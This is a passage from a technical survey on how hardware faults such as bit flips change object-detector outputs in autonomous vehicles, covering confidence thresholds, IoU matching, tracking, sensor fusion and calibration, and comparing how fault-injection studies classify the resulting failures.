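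None of this undermines the main experiment. Ruospo and colleagues injected 112,358 stuck bits across twelve layers, about 9,600 in most of them and 7,128 in the first, which has only 432 weights. They tested each fault on seven images, for a total of about 786,000 runs that took about 44 hours of computing. For the digit classifier, the share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones. For YOLO, only the first convolutional layer stood out.

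One of the seven images produced more unsafe faults than the others in every layer, most clearly in the first. It shows a group of overlapping horses, but in the published example the faulty network detects a single sheep. Ruospo and colleagues attribute the higher number of unsafe faults to the complexity of the scene. The classification rule may also contribute, because each additional object is another chance for the object count or the labels to change.

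The method goes back to a 2019 conference paper by Bosio, Bernardi, Ruospo and Sanchez, *A Reliability Analysis of a Deep Neural Network*. Ruospo and colleagues describe it as one of the first studies of permanent faults in a network's weights. Bosio and colleagues worked entirely in software so that the results would not depend on a particular chip. They warned that each network needs its own analysis and that even updating the weights could change the outcome, a warning Ruospo and colleagues repeat in 2025.

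### Displaced boxes, ghosts and wrong labels

A displaced box can count as one failure or two, depending on the convention. Qutub and colleagues accept a match only if the IoU is at least 0.5 and the classes agree. When a fault shifts the pedestrian's box 20 pixels to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33, so they count one false object and one missed object. They count the same two errors when a correctly placed box has the wrong label. The sorting procedure counts a single wrong detection in both cases, because the detector still reports something where the pedestrian is. Teams that use different conventions can therefore report different numbers of missed pedestrians from identical outputs.

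For a box that moves sideways without changing size, the IoU depends only on the shift s and the width w:

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

A predicted box counts as correctly placed if it is shifted sideways by at most a third of its width, where the IoU is exactly 0.5. For the pedestrian's box, which is 40 pixels wide, the limit is 13 pixels. A shift of 14 to 32 pixels is a wrong detection. From 33 pixels, the IoU is below 0.1, so the two boxes are no longer paired and the shift counts as a no prediction plus an extra box.

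A third of the width is a generous allowance for large objects. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, it is 60 centimetres on the road, which could decide whether there is room to pass. A box that doubles in width around the same centre also counts as correctly placed, because its IoU is still 0.5. Detecting these errors requires a stricter limit. Ruospo and colleagues do not say how they measure their 5%, but if it is a share of the box's width, the pedestrian's box can move by only 2 pixels.

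An extra box, or ghost, is easy to recognise in the sky but harder to recognise near a real object. If a fault removes a pedestrian's box and creates a false car box that overlaps the same spot with an IoU of 0.15, the procedure pairs the two boxes and records one wrong class. It is impossible to tell from the output alone whether the network relabelled and moved one candidate or lost one and produced another. Raising the minimum IoU for pairing makes such accidental pairs rarer, but it also splits more displaced boxes into a miss and a ghost.

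Some wrong labels matter much more than others. *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference* (Rahman, Laskar and Li, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that will still brake if it mistakes a bus for a cab, but may not if it mistakes the bus for an albatross. The paper therefore sorts classes into groups of similar objects and counts a mistake as safety-critical only if it crosses from one group to another among the classes that matter for driving. Hardware faults were up to four times as likely as the network's own errors to cause such mistakes. A network without faults tends to confuse objects that look alike, whereas a flipped exponent bit can give any class the highest score.

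Rahman and colleagues tested image classifiers, but the same grouping works for detectors. Qutub and colleagues allow for it in their matching and also suggest ignoring the class where the vehicle mainly needs to detect obstacles. If pedestrians and cyclists form one group, the cyclist in the table no longer counts as a wrong detection. The experimenter has to choose the groups before looking at the results, because the choice can remove failures from the count.

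### Scores near the threshold

Whether an error counts as incorrect confidence or no prediction depends on which side of the threshold the confidence score ends up, so the class is a poor measure of the error's size. With a threshold of 0.50, a pedestrian whose score drops to 0.51 is a case of incorrect confidence, and one whose score drops to 0.49 is a case of no prediction. The network's output is almost the same in both cases, but the next module receives the pedestrian only in the first. A car whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.51 still counts only as incorrect confidence.

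The failure class also depends on the threshold. A fault that lowers the pedestrian's score to 0.47 counts as no prediction at a threshold of 0.50. At 0.2, the value Autoware uses for camera detections, the pedestrian stays in the list and the same fault counts as incorrect confidence. Two teams could therefore inject the same fault into the same network and report different failures, so a published count of the three classes is hard to interpret without the threshold. The count is more useful if the team also keeps the scores of discarded candidates, which distinguish a near miss at 0.47 from a score that has dropped to 0.01.

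Scores can also rise above the threshold. If a real cyclist's score rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the cyclist appears as an extra box, and the procedure records a wrong detection.

### Empty lists, crashes and late results

An empty list of detections is a valid output, and it is correct when the road is empty. If the fault-free run found a car and a pedestrian, an empty list counts as two cases of no prediction. If the fault-free run also found nothing, the fault is masked. A crash produces no list, so it is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE) and belongs to none of the three classes, even though the pedestrian also goes unreported.

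Detecting a hang requires a timer. In *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, Likhopoy, Park and colleagues describe how engineers at Samsung and Siemens tested a neural network processor for cars. The chip starts a watchdog timer before each test. If the timer runs out before the test reports a pass or a fail, the chip raises a separate alarm for a hang.

Runs with invalid numbers can fit either no prediction or a DUE, because NaN scores produce an empty list if nothing checks for them. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) counts every run with NaN or infinity as a DUE, as Qutub and colleagues do. Fewer than 1% of the memory faults injected into its three detectors and two classifiers ended this way. For a particular vehicle, it is sounder to classify the failure by what the next module receives.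 The failure is a DUE if that module gets an error signal, and no prediction if it gets an empty list that looks normal.

A fault can also slow the chip down without changing any number. Likhopoy and colleagues consider such a fault often safe for the processor itself, and rely on tests of the whole system to catch delays that matter. At 40 frames per second, a correct list of detections that takes 60 milliseconds arrives after the next two images. The three classes do not cover this case because they are defined by the contents of the lists, not their timing. A system that monitors its deadlines can treat the late list as a DUE.

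### Counting objects or images

One fault can cause several failures in one image. It might lower the car's confidence to 0.80, remove the pedestrian's detection and add a ghost detection. The procedure then records one failure of each class. Reporting a result for each object preserves all three, but a single label for the whole image requires ranking the classes, for instance with no prediction first, then wrong detection, then incorrect confidence. Any such ranking is debatable, because a ghost directly ahead may make the vehicle brake hard in fast traffic, while missing a parked car on the far side of the road may have no effect. Counting the failures of each class in each image is safer.

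The failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted by object or by image. In a set of 100 images with ten objects each, one fault might delete all ten objects in a single image, while another deletes one object in each of ten images. Counted by object, both faults have a rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Counted by image, the first has a rate of 1% and the second 10%. Qutub and colleagues prefer to count images, as in their metric IVMOD, because a vehicle processes a stream of frames and the number of corrupted frames matters for its safety. They report the number of false and missed objects separately, since an image with one false object would otherwise count the same as an image with a hundred.

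Rates per image rise with the number of objects, so a detector tested on crowded streets can look more fragile than the same detector tested on motorways. If each object had an independent 1% chance of disappearing, an image with two objects would be corrupted in 2% of runs and an image with 20 objects in 18%. The actual difference is probably smaller because real faults often affect many objects at once.

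### The fault-free run and the true scene

The sorting procedure compares the faulty run only with the fault-free run, as do Ruospo and colleagues and Munir. Qutub and colleagues also use the ground-truth labels to count the false and missed objects in each run, and they record a silent corruption if either count differs between the two runs.

Comparing totals can hide a failure. Suppose the scene also contains a cyclist, whom the detector misses on healthy hardware. A fault then makes the detector miss the pedestrian and raises the cyclist's score above the threshold. The fault-free and faulty runs each have no false objects and one missed object, so Qutub and colleagues would record no corruption. The sorting procedure detects both changes but classifies the correctly detected cyclist as a wrong detection.

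A fault may also improve the result, for example by removing a false alarm that the fault-free detector had raised. Under the rule of Qutub and colleagues, this is still a corruption because the number of false objects has changed. The 2023 monitoring study counts only increases in false or missed objects, which makes sense for measuring harm. Counting changes in both directions is better for measuring how often hardware faults reach the output, since a fault that helps in one image may do damage in the next.

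The two references work best together, because the fault-free run shows what the fault changed and the labels show whether each change made the list better or worse. In the example, the pedestrian would be a harmful no prediction and the cyclist a harmless extra detection.

### The same failures in other schemes

The table shows where the three classes fall in other schemes. The row for Qutub and colleagues assumes that the fault-free detections were correct. The monitoring study gives the same results under that assumption.

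| Scheme | Incorrect confidence | Wrong detection | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruospo and colleagues, classifier | safe below 5%, unsafe above | unsafe | does not arise |
| Ruospo and colleagues, YOLO | safe if the top-ranked score changes by less than 5%, otherwise usually undefined | unsafe if the count or labels change, or if the top-ranked box moves by more than 5% | unsafe, unless an extra box of the same class keeps the total the same |
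| Qutub and colleagues | not counted | one false object, plus one missed object if the class or place of a real object is wrong | one missed object |
| Munir | larger mean drop in confidence | fewer matched boxes if a box moves too far, higher count if there is an extra box | fewer matched boxes and a lower count |
| Likhopoy and colleagues | observed | observed | observed |

The schemes differ most on incorrect confidence. Qutub and colleagues deliberately leave out the confidence score because they consider a false object potentially dangerous whether its confidence is high or low. Their method therefore registers a falling score only once the object drops out of the list of detections. Munir measures confidence separately, then combines it with the other measures in a single rule to decide whether the output is still usable.

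Likhopoy and colleagues classify faults at the chip level, without considering what the output means. They compare selected signals with a fault-free run and call a fault observed if any signal differs. They call it detected if a safety mechanism raises an alarm, which gives four combinations. A fault that is observed but not detected is the chip-level counterpart of an SDC. *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor* (2018) describes dividing errors by severity into tolerable and critical.

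In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) judge a fault by its effect on how the vehicle drives. They inject faults into the perception network YOLOP while it drives a simulated car, and measure how far the car strays sideways, how it accelerates and how comfortable the ride is. By that standard, a missed object is harmless if the car's path stays the same, while even a small deviation in the network's output is serious if it makes the car swerve. This standard is closer to what matters on the road, but the result depends on the control software and driving scenario as well as the detector. Hegde and colleagues tested only two lane-keeping functions, so their results provide little evidence about missed pedestrians.

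## Why a changed confidence matters when the class is still right

Many fault-injection experiments record a failure only when the class or the list of objects changes. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, also counted a large change in the top score as a kind of failure. An ordinary program has one correct output, which an experimenter can compare bit by bit with the fault-free run. An image classifier returns a ranked list of classes with a score for each, and a bit-by-bit comparison would flag differences too small to matter. Li and colleagues therefore defined four kinds of silent data corruption (SDC):

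- SDC-1: the top-ranked class differs from that of the fault-free run.
- SDC-5: the top-ranked class is not among the five highest-ranked classes of the fault-free run.
- SDC-10%: the top-ranked score differs from that of the fault-free run by more than 10%.
- SDC-20%: the top-ranked score differs from that of the fault-free run by more than 20%.

They regard SDC-1 as the most critical because later software usually acts on the top-ranked class. They do not explain why they chose 10% and 20% as thresholds for the score criteria, SDC-10% and SDC-20%. Both score criteria also include faults that change the class. For example, a fault that changes a truck at 0.90 to a bird at 0.60 meets all three criteria. Finding how often the score changes while the class stays right would require subtracting the SDC-1 cases from the SDC-10% cases, but the published rates do not separate them.

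The experiment used four image classifiers, not object detectors, so there were no bounding boxes, confidence threshold or detections that a fault could remove. ConvNet sorts images into 10 classes, while AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN distinguish 1,000. Li and colleagues simulated an accelerator and flipped 3,000 random bits in each latch (a small storage element) of its arithmetic units, one flip per run, in six number formats. NiN outputs only a ranking, so the criteria based on scores did not apply to it.

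In AlexNet, the SDC-1 rate ranged from 0.38% in float32 to 7.19% in a 32-bit fixed-point format that covers a very wide range of values. For AlexNet and CaffeNet, the rates for all four criteria were nearly the same. Li and colleagues explain that when a fault changes the top class among 1,000, the new class usually comes from outside the original top five, and the top score changes by more than 20%. In these two networks, faults therefore probably rarely changed the score by a large amount without also changing the top class.

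ConvNet's SDC-5 rate was low, but its SDC-10% and SDC-20% rates were high compared with those of the other networks. Li and colleagues, who plot these rates without stating the numbers, attribute this to ConvNet's small number of classes, which they say makes its scores more sensitive. A driving detector also has few classes, but YOLO detectors score each class separately, whereas these classifiers' scores must add up to 1, so neither ConvNet's result nor the other networks' carries over directly.

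Because the criteria gave similar results in most of the networks, Li and colleagues used only SDC-1 in the rest of their analysis. In a 2025 retrospective, they repeat this choice and list later studies of how often a low-level error reaches a network's output. The rates range from 0.09% to 1.6%. Two driving networks are at the lower end, with 0.12% and 0.09%, and the rate for a detector from the driving software DriveWorks is listed only as "very low". The studies used different fault models and number formats. The list has no separate figures for changed scores, so it doesn't show how often a fault changes only the confidence.

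### Where a vehicle uses the score

An object drops off the detection list once its confidence score falls below the threshold, but a falling score can also change what the vehicle does before then.

Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes, so a changed score can move the reported box. Suppose the pedestrian has one box that scores 0.62 and a second, 10 pixels to the right, that scores 0.55. If a fault lowers the first box's score to 0.54, suppression keeps the second. The detector then reports the pedestrian 10 pixels to the right with a score of 0.55, although no candidate box has moved. The IoU of 0.6 still counts as the correct place, so the sorting procedure records the fault as incorrect confidence. If two people walk close enough together for suppression to delete one of their boxes, a changed score can change which person the detector reports.

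The tracker may use the score as well. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *ByteTrack*, describe a popular tracker that divides boxes into high-scoring and low-scoring ones, with the boundary at 0.6 by default. It works through each frame as follows:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should now be.
2. It matches high-scoring boxes to the tracks.
3. It tries to match low-scoring boxes to the tracks that are still without a box.
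4. It starts new tracks from the remaining high-scoring boxes and deletes the remaining low-scoring ones as background.

A pedestrian first detected with a score of 0.62 gets a track at once. If a fault lowers the score to 0.59, below the threshold for starting a track, the pedestrian gets none, even though the detector still reports the right class in the right place. A fault that lasts one frame delays the track by one frame, but a wrong weight in memory could delay it until the pedestrian is close enough to score higher. The same drop is nearly harmless for a pedestrian who already has a track, because a low-scoring box can maintain the track.

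Zhang and colleagues included low-scoring boxes in ByteTrack because real objects often score low when partly hidden. In their example, a person's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1. A tracker that accepts only boxes above 0.5 loses the person at 0.4, while ByteTrack can keep tracking them in both low-scoring frames. On a standard set of pedestrian videos, ByteTrack's method confused one person with another 159 times, compared with 291 times for SORT, a simpler tracker. If no box matches a track, ByteTrack keeps the track for 30 frames, or three quarters of a second at 40 frames per second, but does not output its position during that time. Low-scoring boxes help only if the detector passes them on. A detector threshold of 0.50 would remove the person's 0.4 box before the tracker could use it.

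O'Shea-Wheller (2026) points out in *ByteTraX* that fluctuating scores can still break ByteTrack's tracks, because the tracker gives high-scoring boxes priority. O'Shea-Wheller's version treats all boxes above a single low threshold alike and accepts less overlap when matching boxes. It reduced mistaken identities by more than 40% on six benchmarks, which include athletes, ants and deep-sea animals but no dedicated driving videos. Such a tracker should also be less sensitive to score changes caused by hardware faults, though the experiments did not include such faults.

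Sensor fusion combines the object lists from cameras, lidar and radar. *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits of Approximation for Object Detection* (Caro, Tabani and colleagues, 2023) describes it as matching objects by type, size, location and confidence. Fusion can recover an object that the camera discards if another sensor detects it with high confidence. It can also lose an object because its confidence dropped moderately.

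Suppose the software starts from even odds, treats the two sensors' scores as independent probabilities, and multiplies their odds. A camera score of 0.62 gives odds of 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63, and a lidar score of 0.40 gives odds of 0.67. The product is 1.09, or a probability of 0.52. If a fault lowers the camera score to 0.55, the product falls to 0.81 and the probability to 0.45. With a fusion threshold of 0.50, the software then removes the pedestrian from the combined list, although the camera's detector still reports them. Real fusion software may use other rules, but any rule that weights sensors by their scores can be similarly sensitive.

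Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), suggest that uncertainty could also help a voter, a component that chooses between contradictory results. They also expect an autonomous vehicle to drive more defensively when its perception is uncertain. A falsely low confidence score can make such a vehicle brake needlessly, which may be a hazard in dense traffic.

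### When the score rises

A fault that raises a confidence score can be harmful even though the object stays in the list. In experiments by Qutub and colleagues, faults raised the average confidence in YOLOv3 and RetinaNet. Suppose a detector with no hardware fault mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic sign at a confidence of 0.62. A cautious planner may slow down because the score is low, but not if a fault raises it to 0.90.

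A fault that raises a score can also cause a correct box to be deleted. Suppose a badly placed candidate box near the pedestrian scores 0.40, the correct box scores 0.62, and their IoU is 0.35. Because this overlap is above the suppression limit of 0.3, suppression keeps only the higher-scoring box, which is normally the correct one. If a fault raises the bad candidate's score to 0.70, suppression deletes the correct box instead. The detector still reports a pedestrian, but the reported box's IoU with the fault-free box is below 0.5, so the result is a wrong detection.

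In sensor fusion, an extreme confidence score can outweigh the other sensors' scores. If a fault gives a patch of sky a camera score of 0.99 and the lidar score for the same spot is only 0.05, multiplying their odds still yields a probability of 0.84. A very large positive error can produce a score of exactly 1, which has infinite odds, so the combined probability would stay at 1 for any lidar score above 0. Software can prevent this by capping the scores it accepts, say at 0.95, which would lower the combined probability in this example to 0.50.

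Falling scores mainly lead to missed objects and rising scores to false ones, and the two errors have different costs. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, write the total cost of a detector's errors as

total cost = (cost of a missed object × number missed) + (cost of a false object × number false)

Because the harm from each type of error is hard to quantify, a designer can instead limit how often one type occurs, such as by setting a limit of 1% on undetected objects. If an experiment reports only the average size of the score changes, the designer cannot tell which type of error a fault adds to. The designer needs separate counts of rises and falls.

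### The same error at different scores

After the sigmoid function, an error of −0.6 in the raw value takes the pedestrian from 0.62 to about 0.47 but the car only from 0.95 to about 0.91. For small errors, the change in a score s is approximately

change in score ≈ s × (1 − s) × error in raw value

The slope of the sigmoid at a score s is s × (1 − s), which is 0.24 for the pedestrian and 0.05 for the car. The same small error in the sigmoid's input therefore changes the pedestrian's score about five times as much. The slope is steepest at a score of 0.5, which many detectors use as their confidence threshold.

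The detector drops an object when the object's raw value falls below that of the threshold. A threshold of 0.50 corresponds to a raw value of 0, so the pedestrian's raw value can fall by 0.49 and the car's by 2.94. A threshold of 0.20 corresponds to −1.39, which increases these margins to 1.88 and 4.33. Lowering the threshold thus nearly quadruples the pedestrian's margin, but it also makes the detector report more false objects.

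A percentage limit does not account for this margin. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is a drop of only 4%, but the object disappears. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 is a drop of 16%, and the object stays. Applied to each object in a detector's list, the SDC-10% criterion would count the second drop as an error and miss the first. Li and colleagues did not have this problem because their classifiers have no threshold, and SDC-1 counts any change of the top class.

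Scores very close to 1 can hide large errors. An object with a score of 0.999 has a raw value of 6.9. An error of −2 in that value lowers the score only to 0.993, while the same error lowers the pedestrian's score from 0.62 to 0.18. Such extreme scores are common. *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Melotti, Premebida and colleagues, 2022) found that the usual output functions push scores towards 0 or 1, while the raw values are spread more smoothly. This may partly explain why confidence looked comparatively robust in Munir's FIERA experiments. Recording the raw values as well as the scores would show the size of the error.

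### The case for ignoring small changes

Caro and colleagues argue that a detector's small errors hardly affect driving. An error in one intermediate value spreads to many values in later layers, but it weakens along the way, and positive and negative errors partly cancel. They therefore expect slight changes in the scores and positions of many objects rather than a large change in one. If scores shift by at most 5 percentage points, only objects scored between 45% and 55% can cross YOLOv3's default threshold of 50%. The software can also average the confidence over the last three frames, and other sensors may see the same object.

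Researchers tested YOLOv3 on real driving videos, using 16-bit numbers, deliberately imprecise adders and multipliers, and random bit flips in the results, like those a chip might produce at a very low supply voltage. The reference was the fault-free 32-bit version. Flipping a bit in one of every 100,000 results, or about 100,000 flips per frame, left accuracy within about one point of the plain 16-bit version on a 100-point scale. With a flip in one of every 1,000 results, accuracy for single frames fell from 95.0 to 83.8. With averaging over three frames, it fell less, from 96.2 to 88.9. The disagreements with the reference clustered at low confidence.

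These results are impressive because each frame contained far more errors than a particle strike would cause. However, they do not cover the most damaging faults, which are flips in exponent bits. Caro and colleagues flipped only fraction bits because they assumed that the exponent circuits are faster and still work at low voltage, but a particle strike can flip exponent bits too.

The bit flips were also random and new in each frame, so they did not consistently raise or lower an object's score. An error in a stored weight can. If the pedestrian scores 0.62, 0.62 and 0.47 in three frames, the average is 0.57 and the pedestrian stays in the list. If a wrong weight holds the score at 0.47, the average soon falls to 0.47 and the pedestrian is dropped from it.

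Averaging scores over three frames can prolong a large error. If a pedestrian usually scores 0.62 and a fault lowers the score to 0.01 in one frame, the average falls to (0.62 + 0.62 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.42, which is below the threshold. The bad frame stays in the average for three frames, so the detector misses the pedestrian for three frames instead of one. A car that usually scores 0.95 would still be detected after the same error, because its average would be 0.64. Averaging works better against false objects. If a patch of sky scores 0.03 in two frames and 1.00 in one, its average is only 0.35, so the false object never appears.

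Caro and colleagues also point out that most missed vehicles were small in the image, and therefore probably far away, which leaves time to detect them later. This is a fair point about distant cars, but a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van is close and may also get a low confidence score, because the van hides part of the body. Caro and colleagues describe how the other sensors could help, but they had no suitable data to test this.

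### Poorly calibrated scores

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Under the definition in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *Beyond Classification* (2023) calls modern object detectors "intrinsically miscalibrated", and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that they are miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

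Training is one reason a confidence score can differ from the actual chance of being right. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that the labels assign the whole probability to the correct class, which rewards the network for extreme scores. Melotti and colleagues found high scores for false objects as well as real ones. If a score of 0.62 does not mean a 62% chance of being right, it is reasonable to ask why it matters that a fault changes it to 0.55.

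A changed confidence matters because the threshold removes any detection that scores below it, however well or badly the scores are calibrated. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that the scores of correct and false detections overlap considerably, so any threshold removes some real objects. A hardware fault that lowers scores causes more of them to be removed.

Engineers can improve calibration after training. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that a correction fitted to labelled images sharply reduced the calibration error for every detector and dataset tested. But such a correction does not protect objects near the threshold. One common method divides all raw values by a constant. With a constant of 2, the pedestrian's corrected score is 0.56 instead of 0.62, and the car's is 0.81 instead of 0.95. If a fault shifts the raw values by −0.6 before the division,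 the pedestrian's corrected score falls to 0.49 and the car's to 0.76. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector discards the pedestrian with or without the correction. The fault lowers the car's score by 0.05 with the correction and by 0.04 without it, so the measured size of a confidence change depends partly on the calibration method.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) points out that good calibration does not guarantee that a detector finds enough objects. In an experiment on foggy street scenes described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate. A missed object has no score, so calibration measures cover only the objects that the detector reports and do not register when a fault makes it miss a pedestrian.

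Calibration matters more for fusion and planning, where the software may treat the score as a probability. If the scores are badly calibrated, these calculations are wrong even on healthy hardware, and a further change of 0.07 may make little difference. A fault makes well-calibrated scores unreliable for the later software that depends on them, because engineers fit the calibration to the outputs of a healthy chip. The objection is therefore strongest for a vehicle that uses uncalibrated scores only at the threshold, where a change that doesn't cross the threshold has no effect.

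### A narrow lead

A low score can also show how easily a fault could change the class. In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues flipped random bits in the intermediate values of seven image classifiers that used 8-bit numbers. They counted a failure only when a correct class became wrong, but they also examined the scores. In one of their examples, a fault lowers the score for a car from 83% to 58% and raises the score for a truck from 11% to 36%. The classifier still outputs "car", but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 72 to 22 percentage points.

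Top2Diff is the difference between the two highest class scores. Using 1,000 images, one study compared each image's fault-free Top2Diff with the number of faults that changed its class. For AlexNet, the rank correlation was −0.93, where −1 would mean that a larger Top2Diff always goes with fewer failures. The top score alone gave −0.87. When Top2Diff was below 0.01, an average of 11.9% of the faults changed the class, and in the network ResNet50 18% did. Across all images, the average was below 1%. Images with a small Top2Diff fail more often because a small error is enough to put the runner-up on top.

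In a detector with a separate score for each class, a larger lead over the next class makes the label harder to change, and a score further above the threshold makes the object harder to drop from the list. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test detectors, so the size of the effect may differ, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose a wrong weight shifts the pedestrian's raw value by −0.3, and the score falls to 0.55, which still keeps the pedestrian in the list. A shadow then lowers the raw value by another 0.3, the score falls to 0.47, and the pedestrian drops out. Without the fault, the shadow would have lowered the score only to 0.55. The fault did not remove the pedestrian by itself, but it reduced the margin enough for an ordinary change in the scene to do so.

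Mahmoud and colleagues also found a practical use for score changes that leave the class intact. For each run they calculated the loss, which for a single image is the negative logarithm of the correct class's score. In the example with the car, the loss rises from 0.18 to 0.54, a difference of 0.36. They averaged these differences over many faults to rank the parts of a network by vulnerability:

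ΔLoss = average of |fault-free loss − faulty loss|

The ranking closely matched one based on class changes, but on average it needed only about a third as many injected faults. Even when a fault leaves the class unchanged, the change in scores shows how far it pushed the output, which a count of class changes would miss. This is good evidence that changed confidence carries information about more serious failures, at least in classifiers.

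### Failure, warning sign or noise

Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that safety engineers need a yes or no, because a fault is either present or not, and a continuous score helps only in reaching that decision. For changed confidence, the decision depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the confidence score. The change is a failure if it makes a later step act differently in a way that could matter for safety, for instance if the tracker doesn't create a track for the pedestrian or sensor fusion becomes more likely to reject the detection. The detector's output may still count only as incorrect confidence, because the harmful effect appears in the next module.

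Even if no later step acts differently, a changed confidence can be a warning sign when it uses up much of an object's margin, lasts for many frames or shifts in the same direction for many objects. None of these patterns proves a hardware fault on the road, because there is no fault-free run for comparison. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that unfamiliar conditions can also make a detector's confidence too high or too low, and that the effect differs between classes and object sizes.

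A detector's output can change without a hardware fault. In the single-frame tests by Caro and colleagues, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone made YOLOv3 miss 2.8% of the objects in the reference list. If engineers accept the 16-bit version for the vehicle, they have little reason to worry about a brief fault that changes the scores no more than the switch did.

The table compares the criteria, applied to each object separately. It assumes a detector threshold of 0.50 and a tracker that requires a confidence of 0.60 to start a track.

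| Change in score | Relative change | SDC-10% | SDC-20% | Fixed limit of 0.05 | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.49 | −4% | no | no | no | detector |
| 0.62 to 0.59 | −5% | no | no | no | tracker |
| 0.62 to 0.55 | −11% | yes | no | yes | tracker |
| 0.62 to 0.47 | −24% | yes | yes | yes | both |
| 0.95 to 0.91 | −4% | no | no | no | none |
| 0.95 to 0.80 | −16% | yes | no | yes | none |
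| 0.62 to 0.90 | +45% | yes | yes | yes | none |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | +8% | no | no | no | detector |

A fixed limit on the change in confidence is easy to understand and does not depend on the vehicle's settings, so it suits comparisons between detectors. A relative limit is stricter for low scores, which makes sense because low-scoring objects are usually nearer to the threshold. Both limits miss small changes that move a score across a threshold, and both count large changes that do not.

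Experimenters can find the confidence changes that alter a decision by checking which ones cross a threshold, provided they include the tracker's thresholds as well as the detector's. The result holds only for vehicles with those settings. This method also misses a drop in a car's confidence score from 0.95 to 0.61 if no threshold lies between those values, and it cannot detect effects on fusion or planning that involve no threshold.

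An experimenter can address most of these gaps by counting any change that crosses a threshold as a failure and reporting every other change as a share of the object's margin. An error of −0.3 in the raw value uses up 61% of the pedestrian's margin above the detector threshold but only 10% of the car's. The sorting procedure's fixed limit of 0.05 is still useful for a first comparison, as long as the experimenter also publishes the original scores so that others can apply their own thresholds.

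## Wrong detections and missing objects in experiments

Fault-injection experiments on object detectors mostly count the detections that a fault adds, moves, relabels or deletes. Some also measure how much of the image one flipped bit affects and how many frames the errors last.

### Wrong labels, misplaced boxes and ghosts

A fault can make the detector give a real object the wrong class, shift or resize its box, or report an object that isn't there. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for fault analysis and alleviation in accelerator systems* (2021) sorted the errors that faults caused in YOLO's output. In about 70% of them, the boxes still overlapped the correct ones by more than 80%. In about 20%, the class was wrong or the box missed the correct one entirely, and about 10% fell in between. The study attributes the wrong classes partly to YOLO's design, which divides the image into a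 grid and lets each cell predict only one class of object.

The more serious faults produce ghost objects far more often than they just mislabel an object or shift its box. Qutub and colleagues looked only at images in which a bit flip had changed the number of false or missed objects. In YOLOv3, at most about three of the extra false objects per image came from a wrong label alone or a shifted box alone, and in the other two detectors none did. The rest had both the wrong class and the wrong place, or matched no real object. YOLOv3 produced dozens or hundreds of these per corrupted image. A flipped exponent bit does not typically make YOLOv3 just relabel a pedestrian as a cyclist.

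### Lost objects and missing candidates

A fault can remove one object from the list of detections or empty the list. An object can disappear in two ways. The network may still draw a box around the pedestrian but score it at 0.47, so the threshold of 0.50 discards it. Or the network may produce no box that fits the pedestrian. In YOLO, which always outputs the same number of raw candidates, this means that none of the boxes overlaps the pedestrian well enough. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, so it never classifies a pedestrian whose region it did not propose.

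Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.40 restores the pedestrian detection that scored 0.47. It does not help when the detector produces no box for a pedestrian, because the threshold only filters existing boxes.

Both kinds of miss also occur on hardware without faults. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti and Klein, 2026) describes a car that covers 200 by 150 pixels at 10 metres but only 25 by 18 at 80 metres. Detectors give distant objects lower scores even when the detections are correct, so a uniform threshold discards some correct detections. A threshold that varied with distance recovered up to 95 real objects for each false detection it admitted.

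In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects in front of unusual backgrounds and tested five detectors, including YOLO26 and Faster R-CNN. For each object, they checked whether any candidate box reached an IoU of 0.5, whatever its score. With the least fitting backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%, so the problem was mostly missing candidates rather than low scores. Lowering the score threshold almost to zero recovered some of the lost objects but left a substantial gap.

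The same check would work for hardware faults if the experimenter saves the candidates before thresholding. A moderate error in a class score should mostly cause threshold misses, while a large error in the box values can leave an object without any usable candidate. The experiments below compare only the final lists of detections, so their counts of missed objects include both kinds of miss.

### Counting corrupted images

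Qutub and colleagues injected one random bit flip per image, into either a weight or an intermediate value, and removed it before the next image. They ran YOLOv3 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and on two sets of driving scenes, KITTI and Lyft. They ran Faster R-CNN on COCO and KITTI, and RetinaNet on COCO. Each test used 1,000 images and 50,000 flips. All values were float32, and all faults were in convolutional layers.

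Their metric, IVMOD (Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection), has one part for silent corruption and one for detectable errors:

IVMOD_SDC = (1/N) × Σ [(FP ≠ FP′ or FN ≠ FN′) and no infinity or NaN]

IVMOD_DUE = (1/N) × Σ [infinity or NaN]

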